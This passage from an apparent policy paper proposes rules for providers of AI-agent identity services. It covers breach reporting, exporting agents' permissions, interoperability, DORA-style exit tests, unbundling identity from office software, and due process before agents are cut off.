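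Providers can fairly object that early reports are often wrong. Okta, for example, first counted too few affected customers. A hasty report might also alert the intruder. The rule could therefore require very little at first, perhaps only a list of credentials to replace, and allow corrections later. If a warning would help the intruder, a regulator could approve a short delay.

A provider cannot report a breach it has not noticed, and in most known cases outsiders raised the alarm. The reporting rule should therefore also set a deadline for investigating customers' warnings. For outages, providers should publish how many agents failed to renew their access, which no public account has included so far.

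### Moving agents, and testing the move

Portability rules would address lock-in by requiring a provider to export a customer's agents, their owners, their permissions and the rules that govern them in a standard format. In the earlier example of a company with 20 agents and 50 tools, importing the permissions would cut the number of settings involved in the move from as many as 1,070 to 70. The company would not export credentials, because the new provider should issue its own.

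A common format could hold back a young technology because some features, such as Microsoft's agent blueprints, may have no equivalent at other providers. The format could start with the fields that every provider needs, such as the agent's name, owner, tools, permissions and expiry date. The exported file would also show a thief what each agent can access, so the provider should encrypt it and require two administrators to approve each export.

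Even a complete export doesn't help a company switch identity providers if its tools reject the new one. An interoperability rule would require the largest providers to support the ID-JAG standard and to let customers connect competing providers on equal terms. This would address both foreclosure and outages, because in either case a company needs tools that accept a second provider.

If tools must support several identity providers, they can accept each provider's signature only for that provider's own customers. This should address some security staff's worry that the requirement forces tools to trust badly run providers. Regulators could also require a provider to pass a public set of security tests first. They should probably exempt small toolmakers, for whom supporting several providers could be a heavy burden.

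An exit test would show whether a firm can switch identity providers. DORA already requires financial firms to test their exit plans for important services. Once a year, a firm could move ten AI agents to another provider, run them for a day, and record how long the move took and which tasks failed. Being able to switch would help against an outage, a price rise or a government order, unless the same problem affected the second provider.

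Such tests cost money, and a firm that passes one may still be unable to switch providers in a real emergency. If a provider with half the market failed, its competitors would have to double their customer numbers within days, and no single firm's test would show whether they could. Supervisors would need to run an exercise in which many firms switch at once, and DORA allows them to organise crisis exercises across the financial sector. Supervisors could keep costs down by testing only the agents whose failure would matter within a day, such as those that handle payments.

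### Separating products

Bundling rules would address commercial capture. A regulator could require a provider to sell agent identity separately from office software, and limit the discount for buying both to what the provider saves by selling them together. In the earlier example, the two products cost €53 separately and €45 together. If selling them together saved the provider €2, the bundle would have to cost at least €51.

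Customers who like the bundle would pay €6 more, and some small organisations might drop the identity product and go back to stored keys. These are serious drawbacks, which a regulator could reduce by requiring the main product to include basic security, such as blocking an agent and reading its access log, at no extra charge. Okta and Microsoft would then compete on more advanced features. The cost saving would be hard to estimate because the provider holds the figures, so the rule would suit only a provider that a regulator has already found to have lasting market power. It would not address outages or breaches.

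### Due process before a cut-off

The last of the possible rules would protect organisations that run agents from being cut off unfairly, whether by a government or by the provider. A government would need a judge's approval before it could make the provider block an organisation's agents. The organisation would receive notice when the block began, with the reasons and a way to challenge it. A provider acting alone, for example over an unpaid bill, would have to give advance notice. None of this would apply when a company blocks its own agents.

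Officials will object that a judge is too slow when an agent is emptying bank accounts, so the law could let the government order an emergency block that lapses after three days unless a judge extends it. Telling the organisation about a block only when it begins would also give a sanctioned arms dealer no time to move money. In most cases the blocked organisation should keep read-only access to its list of agents, so it can see which agents have stopped and cancel any half-finished payments.

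DORA offers a partial model. It lets suppliers comment before supervisors penalise them, and it gives financial firms time to move before supervisors force them off a service. But these provisions give no comparable protection to an organisation that loses its agents when a foreign government orders a cut-off.

No European or British law could reliably stop an American provider from obeying an American order. DORA does, however, require financial firms to consider how effectively the law works in a supplier's home country before they sign a contract. A rule could also require large providers to keep a current export of each customer's agent records with an independent company in the customer's own country. After a cut-off, the customer could use that copy to rebuild its agents' permissions with another provider, even if the original provider could no longer communicate with it.
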